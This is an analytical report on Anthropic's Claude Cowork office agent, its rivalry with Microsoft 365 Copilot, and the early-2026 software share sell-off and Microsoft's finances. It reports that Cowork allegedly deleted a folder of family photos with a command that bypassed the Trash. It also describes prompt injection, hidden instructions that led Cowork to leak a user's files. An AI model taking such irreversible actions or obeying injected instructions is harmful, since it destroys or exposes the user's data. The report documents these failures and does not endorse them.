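Switching is also expensive. An organization that leaves Microsoft 365 has to move its mail, calendars and files, set up permissions again and replace spreadsheets that depend on Excel features. Employees have to learn new programs, and the employer may have to pay for both services for a while. The 100-person firm would save $23,400 a year, or $234 per employee, by choosing Workspace over Microsoft 365 with the $21 Copilot for everyone. If an hour of an employee's time costs $50, a move that takes five hours per person would use up the first year's saving. A firm that plans to keep Workspace for many years might still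 find the move worthwhile, but one that had bought Copilot for only a few people would save almost nothing.

Bloomberg Government attributes Microsoft's advantage with corporate customers to its long history of selling them software and cloud services. That history does not help the consumer Copilot app, because someone who prefers Gemini can install it in a minute and has no files to move.

The paid Copilot add-on is easier to replace than Microsoft 365 itself. A customer can keep Word, Excel and Outlook, let its Copilot licences lapse at the next renewal, and buy Gemini Enterprise or ChatGPT for the employees who want an assistant. It would lose some of Copilot's integration with the Office programs but would not have to migrate its email. Only 3.3% of Microsoft 365 business seats had Copilot, so a rival could sell to most customers' employees without displacing it.

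## Anthropic's Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026, having developed it from a tool for programmers. Like ChatGPT or Gemini Enterprise, it was a possible substitute for the Copilot add-on. But it works with the files on a person's computer and returns a finished spreadsheet, report or sorted folder instead of answering in a chat window.

### From Claude Code to Cowork

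That tool, Claude Code, came out in February 2025. A programmer describes what is needed, and Anthropic's model Claude reads the project's files, writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes. An agent that can do this can also do many other tasks, because a short program can rename photographs or add up invoices. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files*, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said his team had seen people use it to build slide decks, clean up email, cancel subscriptions, recover wedding photos from a hard drive and control an oven. Anthropic's own marketing and data staff had started using Claude Code instead of the company's chatbot, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*.

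Most office workers would never have tried Claude Code, however, because of its name and because people mainly used it through a terminal, a window for typing commands. Cowork put the same agent in a new tab of Claude's desktop app. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, the programmer Willison (2026) described it as "regular Claude Code wrapped in a less intimidating default interface", with safety settings that the user no longer had to configure.

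*Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic built Cowork in about a week and a half, mostly using Claude Code. Felix Rieseberg, an engineer on the team, gave the same figure to the newsletter company Every, but added that the team had been making prototypes since before Christmas. The figure also excludes work on the underlying agent, which had been on the market for almost a year. Even so, Anthropic had shown that it could turn a programming product into an office product very quickly.

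### How Cowork carries out a task

Suppose an employee has a folder of 40 photographs of receipts from a business trip and needs an expense spreadsheet. The employee opens the Cowork tab, gives Claude access to the folder and asks for a table with the date, shop, category and amount of each receipt, plus a total for each category. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), used a similar example.

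Claude makes a plan, and the app shows its progress step by step. To run programs, the app starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own, and gives it access to the chosen folder. The model runs in Anthropic's data centers and sends commands to the virtual machine. In this case, Claude would list the files, read the images, and write a program that puts the data into an Excel file with formulas for the totals. If the program fails, Claude reads the error message, changes the code, and tries again. It can also split a large job among several copies of itself working at the same time, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Announces Claude CoWork*.

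Some of the receipts may be in the employee's email. Claude can get them through a connector, which links it to an outside service, or through a Chrome extension that lets it use websites where the employee is already logged in. While Claude works, the employee can do something else or send further instructions, which Claude follows without starting over. Anthropic says Claude asks before taking any significant action. When Claude finishes, the spreadsheet is in the folder and can be opened in Excel.

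In early 2026, a chat assistant could do parts of this job, but the user had to connect them. In *What Claude Cowork Actually Does*, a post on a Duke University blog, Toback (2026) compared Cowork with Claude's ordinary chatbot. With the chatbot, the user had to upload the receipts by hand and copy the output of one step into the next request. The chatbot could write a program to extract the data, but the user had to install whatever the program needed and run it. When Toback gave Cowork a purchasing-card receipt, it wrote the program, ran it, fixed an error and returned the finished files.

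Toback found Cowork much less useful for producing a single document or a script to share with colleagues. The chatbot produced nearly the same result and was available on every computer. Cowork helped most with jobs that had many files and several steps, especially for people who could not run code themselves.

### The rollout and the plugins

Anthropic called Cowork a research preview, meaning an early version that it expected to change, and expanded access over four weeks.

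| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Subscribers to Claude Max, on Apple's macOS only | $100 or $200 a month |
| 16 January | Subscribers to Claude Pro | $20 a month |
| 23 January | Organizations on the Team and Enterprise plans | Paid by the employer |
| 10 February | Users of Windows, on all paid plans | As above |

Cowork did not run on Windows for most of its first month. Its first users were Mac owners who were already paying Anthropic at least $100 a month.

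Anthropic released job-specific plugins for Cowork 18 days after launching Cowork itself, though some coverage treats the two as one release. It announced the plugins in a blog post, *Customize Cowork with plugins*, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says New Cowork Plugins Tailor Claude to Specific Job Functions* dates to Friday 30 January. Software shares fell sharply after the plugin release, not after Cowork's launch.

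A plugin is a set of files containing instructions for a type of work, connections to the programs used for it, and ready-made commands. Anthropic published 11 plugins that its own staff had been using. The legal plugin reviewed documents, flagged risks and tracked compliance. The finance plugin analyzed accounts and built financial models. The sales plugin could look up potential customers and prepare follow-ups using a company's customer database. Others covered areas such as marketing, customer support and biology research.

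The plugins gave the existing model instructions for doing a job, rather than adding a new model with legal or financial training. Customers could edit these instructions. A law firm, for example, could add a list of clauses it never accepts and have Claude check each contract against it. Plugins were quick to produce because they didn't require a new model, but the usefulness of a legal plugin still depended on how well Claude could read a contract.

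On 24 February Anthropic added plugins for human resources, investment banking and other fields, as it announced in *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* (2026). The same day, it enabled Claude to analyze data in Excel and turn the results into a PowerPoint presentation through add-ins inside Microsoft's programs.

### What the first testers found

Several writers tried Cowork on their own work soon after its release. The tests in this table come from Willison, Every's *Vibe Check* and Tech Brew's *Thanks to Claude Cowork, I’m finally at inbox zero* (2026).

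| Tester | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Willison | Find blog drafts that were nearly ready and not yet published | Ran 44 searches to check 46 drafts and gave useful suggestions, though one text had already appeared elsewhere |
| Every | Work out how a manager had spent the past month from his calendar | Sorted the meetings accurately after about an hour |
| Every | Find out how many readers had clicked a button | Found the number on an analytics website through the browser |
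| Every | Proofread a Google Docs document using suggested edits | Had trouble selecting text and making the changes |
| Tech Brew | Collect a month of receipts from email and add them up | Slow but accurate |
| Tech Brew | Clear out a mailbox with more than 10,000 messages | Cut the storage in use from 64% to 31% in an hour or two |
| Tech Brew | Find a PDF downloaded that day and summarize it | Failed because the file was too large |
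| Tech Brew | Pick out the main technology news of the past 24 hours | Kept including stories that were several days old |

Every's testers were most impressed by how long Cowork kept going. It worked through the calendar for an hour, while the chatbot would have stopped for confirmation after a few turns. The testers liked the concept more than the execution, and thought people accustomed to chatbots would need time to learn to hand over a task and come back later.

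Tech Brew's reviewer, Toback, was less enthusiastic, concluding that Cowork was not worth $100 a month but might be worth $20. Nearly every step triggered a permission request, which reduces the benefit of delegating the work. When Toback's internet connection dropped for a couple of minutes during a task, Cowork stopped working until Toback cleared the app's stored data.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), Anthropic answered concerns about careless AI output by pointing out that Cowork was built like Claude Code, which software engineers trusted for serious work. This is only partly reassuring. A program that doesn't work usually produces an error message, which helps Claude correct it. If Claude reads $18 as $13 on a blurred receipt, the spreadsheet will still open, but the total will be wrong. Someone has to check the figures against the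 receipts, just as someone has to check Copilot's summaries.

These tests show what Cowork could do, but they are too few to establish how often it failed. Every had early access, invited Anthropic staff to join its livestreamed test and sells AI training to companies, so its criticism of Cowork is more persuasive than its praise.

### Deleted files and hidden instructions

Cowork's most serious failures involved deleting files. In February the venture capitalist Nick Davidov reported that he had asked it to organize his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, and that it had deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists the case as an allegation. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, Cowork deleted more than 15,000 photos with a command that bypassed the Trash. Futurism reported that Davidov got them back because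 Apple's iCloud still had an earlier copy. InfoQ also cites GitHub and Reddit posts about the accidental loss of 11 gigabytes of files, but gives no details that would let readers check them.

The virtual machine does not prevent this kind of accident. It keeps Claude out of folders that the user hasn't shared, but Claude works on the original files in shared folders. Anthropic had warned at launch that Claude could delete files if told to and might misinterpret an instruction. *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by 24 January the company had added a protection against deletion after another user lost files. If Davidov's account is right, this protection was not enough. A backup or a copy of the folder would have been a safer precaution.

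A document or web page can also contain hidden instructions that an agent may follow instead of the user's, an attack called prompt injection. It is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot that only writes text, because an agent can open files and use the internet. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) reported that security researchers had shown how an attacker could make Cowork leak a user's files.

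Anthropic had built defenses against such attacks but acknowledged that they could fail. Its help page advised users to keep sensitive material such as financial documents away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. Willison thought it unfair to expect people who aren't programmers to recognize them. The advice about financial documents is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advertising, which featured expense reports. Companies would find it even harder to keep sensitive material away from Cowork, because many of the files on which an agent would save the most time are confidential.

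### How popular Cowork was

Cowork got a lot of attention in the press and on social media. Quartz's *Early adopters are raving about Anthropic's Claude Cowork* describes users praising it online as a housekeeping service for messy laptops, and NDTV's *Anthropic Predicts Demand For Cowork Agent To Dwarf Claude Code*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that it "quickly made a splash online". But there is only weak evidence that it gained a very large number of users.

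Some of the evidence concerns products other than Cowork. The "viral product launch" mentioned in Nolan's article of 24 January was that of Claude Code. The article also cites figures showing that Claude's web audience had more than doubled since December 2024 and that daily desktop visitors had risen 12% since the start of the year. These figures cover Claude as a whole, and website visits do not measure how many people used an agent inside the desktop app.

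Downloads are no better a measure, because the US download ranking that Claude topped during the Pentagon dispute covered phone apps. Cowork did not reach phones until July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork breaks off the laptop and onto your phone*.

The closest thing to a measurement of Cowork's adoption is a comparison Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, made in an interview on 1 April. He said adoption in the first few weeks had been stronger than Claude Code's in a comparable period a year earlier, but gave no number of users. Claude Code had also started as a specialist tool when Anthropic was much less prominent, while Cowork was released to subscribers who already had the desktop app or could install it at no extra cost. Cowork's early adoption could easily have been stronger than Claude Code's and still have left it with far fewer regular users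 than Copilot.

### How it competed with Copilot

Cowork did much of the same work as Microsoft 365 Copilot, including drafting reports, making spreadsheets and slides, summarizing documents and dealing with email. The day after the launch, Nolan wrote that Anthropic was now competing more directly with Copilot. Willison expected Google and OpenAI to release similar agents, and Microsoft announced its own, Copilot Cowork, on 9 March.

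Claude Cowork could create and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files without a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, and users could open those files in the Office programs. It therefore competed with the Copilot add-on, not with Microsoft 365 itself.

Cowork also had a different buyer from Copilot. Employers buy Copilot, and may first have to do the security work described earlier. From 16 January, anyone with a Mac could subscribe to Claude Pro for $20 and start using Cowork the same day. A self-employed consultant could do this freely, but an employee of a large company might need permission to install the app or use it with the company's files, so employers could limit how far Cowork spread through individual purchases.

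The lower price did not necessarily make Cowork cheaper than Copilot. InfoQ estimates that one session with complex file work could use as much of a subscriber's allowance as 50 to 100 ordinary messages. The $20 plan could be enough for someone with one long job a week, but people who relied on Cowork every day might need the $100 plan, which cost more than three Copilot seats.

Copilot was better placed than Cowork to find information scattered across a company, though Cowork was better at finishing a long job once it had the material. In the earlier supplier contract example, Copilot found the emails and the latest draft by itself. Cowork started with a folder, where it could correct the delivery dates in the draft and save a new version, but it needed a working connector or access to the employee's browser to find the emails. When Every's testers wanted a reply to an email, the Gmail connector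 failed and Cowork had to use Chrome.

Anthropic wanted to sell Cowork to the same employees to whom Microsoft was selling Copilot. Smith said that engineers make up only 2% to 5% of the staff of an average large company, so in a firm of 10,000 people at most 500 would be obvious customers for Claude Code. Cowork was meant for the rest. In April, in *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, Anthropic reported that the vast majority of Cowork's use came from outside engineering teams. Departments such as finance and legal mostly used it for tasks around their core work, such as project updates and slides for meetings, rather than for the core work itself. Anthropic published no totals with this finding. If the finding is accurate, Cowork was taking on the kind of routine work that Microsoft had long promoted Copilot for.

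### Audit and administration in companies

Cowork suited individuals better than large organizations, especially organizations that must keep records of how employees handle data. Microsoft's Purview logs every Copilot interaction, but Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), as it stood in late March, told customers that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, a service through which companies retrieve records of their employees' use of Claude. Conversation histories stayed on employees' computers, where administrators could not manage or export them. If confidential data leaked, a company might not be able to tell which files Cowork had opened. Anthropic advised customers who needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work.

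Administrators also had little control over who could use Cowork. It was on by default, with a single switch for the entire organization. A company that wanted to try it with only 50 people had to ask Anthropic for help. The first plugins were saved on individual computers, so companies could not distribute them centrally until Anthropic introduced private plugin collections on 24 February. That day, Anthropic also gave administrators a way to monitor usage and costs, but said this did not replace an audit log.

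Syracuse University kept Cowork disabled for everyone because of these gaps, although it already offered Claude's chatbot to staff and students, as it explained in February in *Claude Cowork*. Its main reason was the lack of audit records. It also worried that people might share a folder containing student records without understanding what Claude could do with it. One university doesn't represent all large customers, but banks and hospitals have similar duties to account for their data.

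Each session belonged to one person on one computer, which was also a problem for teams. Toback could share the finished files, but colleagues could not join the session or run their own tasks in it.

Anthropic addressed some of these weaknesses in the following months. When Cowork left preview in April, administrators on the Enterprise plan could turn it on for selected groups, and companies could set spending limits for each team. The Compliance API later began to cover Cowork for Enterprise customers, at first as a test version, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. The audit log still did not cover Cowork in September, according to *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from Harmonic Security, which sells security products for AI tools.

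## The fall in software shares and the risk to Microsoft's business

On 3 February 2026, two trading days after Anthropic released its plugins for Cowork, investors sold shares in software and data companies across the United States and Europe. Many feared agents would take over work people did with those companies' products. Microsoft's shares fell too, but their worst day had come on 29 January, the day before the plugin release. That fall followed Microsoft's quarterly results and had more to do with data centers and OpenAI than with agents.

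### Microsoft's results and the fall of 29 January

Microsoft's results for October to December 2025 beat forecasts. Revenue rose 17% to $81.3 billion, and adjusted earnings were $4.14 a share, above the $3.91 analysts had expected. Yet the shares closed 10% lower the day after the results came out, at $433.50, and Microsoft lost $357 billion in market value, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft’s historic plunge* (2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) ranks this as the second-largest one-day loss in stock market history. The largest was the chipmaker Nvidia's $593 billion loss in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a low-cost AI model.

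One cause was Microsoft's capital expenditure, which had risen 66% in a year to $37.5 billion, mostly for chips and data centers. Meanwhile, the growth of its cloud business, Azure, had slowed slightly to 39%. Analysts had expected 39.4%, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft suffers sharpest one-day stock fall since 2020* (2026). (GeekWire compares the forecast with 38%, Azure's growth after removing currency effects, which makes the miss look larger.) The 0.4-point miss was small, but it coincided with record spending, and Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley told Microsoft's executives on the earnings call that investors were worried about the return.

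Hood answered that Microsoft had kept scarce chips for its own products, which include Copilot. Microsoft gives up cloud revenue when it uses chips for Copilot, and it may get little in return if few customers buy the assistant.

GeekWire thought investors worried most about Microsoft's remaining performance obligation, the revenue that customers have contracted for and the company has not yet recorded. It had reached $625 billion, and about 45% of it, or roughly $281 billion, came from OpenAI. Roytburg (2026), in *Microsoft’s $440 billion wipeout, and investors angry about OpenAI’s debt, explained*, points out that OpenAI's revenue had barely passed $20 billion in 2025 and that it had promised about $1.4 trillion to its suppliers of computing power and energy. OpenAI had therefore committed to pay Microsoft about 14 times its annual revenue, and could do so only if it grew very quickly or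 kept raising money.

When an analyst asked about this, Hood pointed to the other 55%, roughly $350 billion, which had grown 28% and came from many customers and industries. This is good evidence of demand from other customers, but it doesn't show what happens if OpenAI cannot pay. Hood also said that Microsoft had already sold much of its new chip capacity for the chips' entire useful life, though such contracts protect Microsoft only as long as the customers stay solvent.

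Microsoft's forecast for the segment that includes Windows was also more than $1 billion below what analysts expected. The coverage also mentioned Copilot's 3.3% paid share. Analysts at the bank UBS told clients that Copilot was not the reason Microsoft 365's business revenue grew, although Hood had named it as a leading cause of growth in revenue per user. A rough calculation supports UBS's view. If Microsoft added about nine million Copilot seats during the year and charged the full $30 a month for all of them throughout the quarter, those seats would have brought in just over $800 million. Microsoft 365's business revenue grew by about $3.4 billion, so Copilot could explain at most a quarter of the growth.

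Rivals had some influence on the mood. On the day of the fall, Lee (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Has Lost Its AI Sparkle* that the AI story of the year so far was Gemini's success with consumers and Anthropic's with coding and Cowork. But none of the seven analysts who asked questions on the call mentioned Gemini or Cowork.

### The sell-off of early February

The plugins came out on a Friday, and the heaviest selling of shares linked to them began the following Tuesday.

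| Date in 2026 | News | Falls in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Microsoft's results, published the evening before | Microsoft 10% |
| 3 February | Reaction to the Cowork plugins of 30 January | LegalZoom 19.7%, Thomson Reuters 16%, RELX 14%, Wolters Kluwer 13%, London Stock Exchange Group 13%, FactSet 10.5%, Microsoft 2.9% |
| 4 February | Selling spreads to Asia | Fujitsu, NEC and Nomura Research 8% to 11%, an index of Indian software exporters 6% |
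| 5 February | Selling continues, and a broker downgrades Microsoft | ServiceNow 7.6%, Microsoft 5%, Salesforce 4.7% |
| 23 February | Anthropic promotes Claude Code for updating old bank and government software | IBM 13.2% |

Shares in companies that serve lawyers fell furthest on 3 February because one of the 11 plugins reviewed legal documents. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, and RELX and Wolters Kluwer sell similar services. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), said of the reaction that investors sometimes sell before they have examined the news.

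Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) described Anthropic's product as a new legal AI model, but it was a plugin that contained neither a new model nor a library of court decisions. According to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, the plugin threatened the tools Thomson Reuters sells for automating legal tasks, which had become a major source of growth, more than it threatened the company's database.

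Good results did little to calm investors. Thomson Reuters reported earnings largely in line with estimates on 5 February and raised its dividend, but its shares fell another 5.6%. *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (Chessum, 2026) reports that by 11 February, shares in many leading software companies had fallen 20% to 40% in a few weeks, although most of the companies had met or beaten earnings forecasts. Toby Ogg, an analyst at JP Morgan, told Reuters that investors were asking about growth well beyond the usual three-year forecasts. They worried about new competitors built around AI, and about customers who might write their own software instead of buying it. Because these worries were about later years, quarterly results could not settle them, and the fall in prices is not evidence that customers had started to leave.

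Some of the selling had other causes. In a Reuters report of 5 February, Singh and Ahmed describe investors moving from technology into energy, industrial and consumer goods companies, and others who had to sell quickly because they had borrowed to invest. Bitcoin fell 13% the same day. Chessum's data show that investors, usually betting on a fall, had been borrowing more software shares since September 2025, four months before Cowork appeared. The fall also spread to lenders. Software companies accounted for about 13% of the riskier corporate loans that banks had sold on to investors, according to *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks*, and prices of these loans had dropped since mid-January.

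Estimates of the total loss range from about $1 trillion to $2 trillion because they cover different companies and periods. Singh and Ahmed give about $1 trillion for the software and services companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, between 28 January and 5 February. The other article's headline figure of $1.6 trillion covers the companies in one software fund since the start of the year. *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull market* (Edwards, 2026) gives $2 trillion for a single week, but also reports that the S&P 500 as a whole was just below its record by 9 February, so investors who had turned against software had not turned against shares in general.

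The $1 trillion figure includes Microsoft, whose loss on 29 January makes up more than a third of it. Many people attributed the total to the plugins, but Microsoft's loss came before them. US software shares fell nearly 13% over the five sessions to the close on 3 February. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) puts that day's fall at nearly 4%, so the shares had lost about 9% before the reaction to the legal plugin began.

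The clearest case of a share price responding to an Anthropic announcement came on 23 February, when IBM's shares had their worst day since October 2000 (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*). Anthropic had published a blog post that day saying Claude Code could help customers modernize COBOL systems in months instead of years. COBOL is an old programming language that many banks and governments still run on IBM computers. Investors were reacting to Anthropic's description of its own product, not to any report that IBM had lost a customer.

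### How much of Microsoft's fall came from Cowork

Axios' *Microsoft launches AI tool that competes with Anthropic* (2026) says that Cowork cut Microsoft's value by hundreds of billions of dollars, including about $220 billion in one week. That was probably the week of the plugin sell-off, when Microsoft's shares fell 6.5%, from about $430 at the close on 30 January to about $402 on 6 February, a loss of roughly $210 billion. Cowork may well have caused much of that week's loss, but Microsoft had already lost more, $357 billion, on the day after its results.

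Longer comparisons have the same problem. On 9 March Kahn reported that Microsoft's shares had fallen more than 14% since Cowork's debut, but that figure includes the 10% fall of 29 January. Without that day's fall, the shares would have lost only about 5% over those eight weeks.

Microsoft's shares kept falling in March. On 30 March, Sophia (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils AI upgrades, rolls out Copilot Cowork to early-access customers* that they were down nearly 25% for the year, on course for their worst quarter since the 2008 financial crisis. They ended the quarter down 23%, compared with 7% for the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, according to Semafor's *Microsoft down, OpenAI up on stock markets* (2026). Leaving out 29 January, the shares lost about 14% in the quarter. Cowork was only one cause of that 14% loss, along with the general decline in technology shares,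 a war in Iran that had raised energy prices, and continuing doubts about Microsoft's spending. Semafor reports that investors worried about the effect of energy costs on data centers and about Microsoft's chatbot losing ground to rivals.

Two analysts downgraded Microsoft's shares in February over a combination of these concerns. Brad Reback of the investment bank Stifel stopped recommending the shares on 5 February and cut his price target from $540 to $392. His reasons included Azure's shortage of capacity, Google's rapid gains in AI, Anthropic's momentum and rising costs, according to Tatananni's *Microsoft Stock Gets a Rare Downgrade*. Four days later Ben Reitzes of Melius Research cut his target from $475 to $430. He expected Microsoft's spending to reduce its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, according to Oninvest's *Microsoft stock received its second downgrade in a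 week. What went wrong?* (2026).

When Stifel downgraded Microsoft, 60 of the 64 analysts in a FactSet poll still rated it a buy, and none advised selling. Brokers seldom tell clients to sell large companies, so the analysts' arguments are more informative than their ratings. Citi thought Copilot was gaining momentum, and Bernstein thought Microsoft was right to favor its own products over short-term Azure growth, according to Newsquawk's *Sell side on Microsoft* (2026). Dan Ives of Wedbush told clients to treat the fall as a chance to buy, though he, Citi and Bernstein all cut their price targets.

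Kyle Levins, an analyst at the investment firm Harding Loevner, which owned $219 million of Microsoft shares, was more worried about Copilot. He told CNBC that it might not have met Microsoft's expectations and that new competitors could enter its market (Moneywise, 2026).

### Fewer employees, fewer seats

Agents could harm Microsoft even if no customer cancelled Microsoft 365. If an accounts department of ten can do the same work with eight people and an agent, the company needs two fewer user licences. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment firm Schroders, told Reuters that AI was "threatening the traditional model of charging per software user" because it allowed businesses to do more with fewer staff.

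Microsoft could make up for lost seats by selling Copilot to more of the remaining employees. The following example uses assumed prices and does not estimate Microsoft's actual revenue. A group of customers has 10,000 seats of a $60-a-month suite, the price Kahn gives for the E5 plan, and pays another $30 a month for Copilot on 3.3% of them, for an average of about $61 per seat. The customers then cut their staff by 10%.

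| | Before the cuts | After the cuts, same paid share | After the cuts, revenue restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite seats | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Copilot seats | 330 | 297 | 2,330 |
| Paid share | 3.3% | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Monthly suite revenue | $600,000 | $540,000 | $540,000 |
| Monthly Copilot revenue | $9,900 | $8,910 | $69,900 |
| Monthly total | $609,900 | $548,910 | $609,900 |

If Microsoft lost suite seats, customers would have to buy seven times as many Copilot seats to keep its revenue level. The suite costs twice as much as Copilot and everyone has it, so a modest loss of suite seats outweighs a large gain in Copilot sales.

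The result depends heavily on prices. Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft (2026), reported in April that many customers paid 20% to 40% less than the list price for Copilot. The paid share would have to reach 31% with a 20% discount and 41% with a 40% discount. For small firms on the $12.50 Business Standard plan with the $21 Copilot, a paid share of about 10% would be enough, because each lost seat costs Microsoft much less.

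Microsoft's seat numbers did not show such a decline. Paid Microsoft 365 business seats grew 6% in the year to December 2025, and Microsoft said they had increased in every customer segment. Revenue from the cloud version of Microsoft 365 for businesses grew 17%, so revenue per seat rose by about 10%, or 7.5% excluding currency effects. A company losing its position in office software would not normally increase both its seats and its revenue per seat.

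These figures are less reassuring about the future. They predate Cowork, and most of the growth came from small businesses and frontline workers, whose plans tend to be cheaper and whose jobs are often not ones that office agents would replace. Hood also said that Microsoft 365 customers often sign three-year contracts, so an employer that cut its office staff in February 2026 might keep paying for their seats until 2027 or 2028.

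Microsoft's best answer is to charge for the work agents do. On a later earnings call, Nadella said any per-user business would become "a per-user and usage business" (The Decoder, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is more about getting intense users and intense usage than seat counts*). In the example, Microsoft loses about $61,000 a month when the customers cut 1,000 jobs, which it could recover by charging $6.80 a month for usage on each remaining seat. If each lost job had cost the customers $5,000 a month, they would save $5 million a month, and the extra charges would take little more than 1% of that.

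Customers may not welcome this change. Jared Spataro, Microsoft's marketing chief for AI at work, told Kahn in March that customers wanted to pay per user, at least for now. Usage charges also won't make up for lost seats unless customers use Microsoft's agents. If Anthropic's agent does the work of the 1,000 people, customers will pay Anthropic for it.

### Work in a rival's agent

In the days after Cowork's launch, Microsoft product leaders told colleagues that it looked like a competitor to Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to someone who attended the meetings and spoke to The Information. Axios reports that Anthropic wanted to become the interface through which people use software, rather than replace it. That could be nearly as bad for Microsoft as having its software replaced. An employee who asks Claude for a budget and gets a finished spreadsheet may open Excel only to check the totals.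 After a few years of this, the employer might wonder whether everyone needs the more expensive Microsoft 365 plans.

Microsoft accepted that people might spend less time in its programs. At a Morgan Stanley conference in March, it discussed office software becoming "headless", with agents doing the work behind the scenes, according to Quartr's *Microsoft (MSFT) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026). In an interview published by the brokerage Longport, Nadella said he expected the business of selling tools to people to essentially become one of supporting agents, which also need somewhere to store, find and manage their work.

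The main argument for Microsoft's position is that it already holds its customers' work data. Nadella told investors in January that the most important database in any company that uses Microsoft is the one underneath Microsoft 365, because it records who the employees are, what they are working on and how they work together. Microsoft's comparison of Copilot with Claude's plan for large companies says that Claude has few ready-made connectors and must be explicitly directed to information in Microsoft 365. Microsoft has an interest in criticizing a competitor, but early testers of Cowork had similar trouble with its Gmail connector.

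This advantage will shrink if connectors improve, because customers own their data and can let another company's agent read them. Microsoft would then lose Copilot sales before it lost subscriptions. In the worked example, Copilot brings in only 1.6% of revenue. Losing all of that revenue would hardly hurt Microsoft at first, but the company would no longer have the product that was supposed to compensate for lost seats.

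Doubts about Claude Cowork's security give Microsoft more time to respond. Spataro told Kahn that Cowork is a "fantastic tool" but that its use of files on individual computers raises security concerns in large companies. Its lack of audit records supports his point, since a bank that cannot tell what an agent has read is unlikely to give it to 20,000 people. But Anthropic began adding these security controls within months.

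Microsoft's file formats offer weaker protection. Cowork saves its work as Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, which keeps the formats in use and gives people a reason to have the programs. But Google's programs can also open these files, and someone who only reads a report does not need the full version of Word.

Microsoft also earns money when some of its rivals succeed. It sells access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Azure, and more than 1,500 customers had used both by January. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buying a large amount of computing power from Azure, and Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest $15 billion in Anthropic. If an employee uses Claude instead of Copilot, Microsoft may still receive some of the money.

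Microsoft would make less profit on that cloud revenue, though. In the last quarter of 2025, operating profit was 60% of revenue in the segment that contains Microsoft 365 and 42% in the segment that contains Azure. At these average rates, Microsoft would need $1.43 of cloud revenue to replace the profit on each dollar of lost office revenue. It would also get no Azure revenue from customers who move to Gemini, because Google runs Gemini in its own data centers.

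### The cost of running AI

Traditional office software costs its maker very little each time someone uses it, but Copilot's costs rise with every request. Conversations per user had doubled in a year, while Microsoft had gotten 50% more work from its equipment when running OpenAI's models for its Copilots. If both figures applied to the same requests and conversations stayed the same length, the cost of serving each user would still have risen by a third, while the price per seat stayed at $30 or less.

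So far, the effect is visible mainly in the cloud business. Microsoft Cloud, which combines Azure with the company's other online services, had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the services) of 67% in the last quarter of 2025. This was down from a year earlier, and Hood expected about 65% in the next quarter because of investment in AI. Stifel forecast that Microsoft's overall gross margin would fall to 63%, compared with a consensus of 67%, according to *Microsoft shares fall 1.7% premarket as Stifel downgrades to Hold* (2026). At late-2025 revenue, that difference of four percentage points would be worth about $3.3 billion a quarter.

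In the segment that contains Microsoft 365, by contrast, the gross margin rose. Hood said growing Copilot use had raised costs, but greater efficiency had more than offset the increase. This is evidence against the fear that AI was already eroding the profits of office software. It is weaker evidence because few business seats had the paid Copilot, so its costs were still spread over a very large number of customers who hardly used AI.

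The costs would matter more if Copilot sold well. If, again only for illustration, the suite has a gross margin of 80% and Copilot has a gross margin of 50%, then raising the paid share to 26% in the earlier example would restore Microsoft's revenue after the job cuts, but its gross profit would still be nearly 4% lower than before. Microsoft does not publish Copilot's margin, so investors could not tell how accurate these assumptions are. Usage charges would also help make up the lost profit.

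The spending of early 2026 will also take years to show up fully in profits. About two-thirds of the $37.5 billion went on chips and other short-lived equipment, and Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so that quarter's purchases will add about $1 billion to its costs in each of the next 24 quarters. The spending reduces cash immediately. Microsoft's operations brought in $35.8 billion in the quarter, but its free cash flow was $5.9 billion, which is why Reitzes was worried about it. When the shares closed at a 52-week low in late June, Quartz (2026) attributed the fall to investors' impatience with the cost of data centers.

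## Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's product built with Anthropic

Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, its own agent for office work, on 9 March 2026, eight weeks after Claude Cowork came out. An employee can give it a whole assignment, such as preparing for a customer meeting, and it does the work inside Microsoft 365. Microsoft built it with Anthropic, whose plugins had set off heavy selling of software shares, including Microsoft's, in February.

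### What Microsoft took from Anthropic

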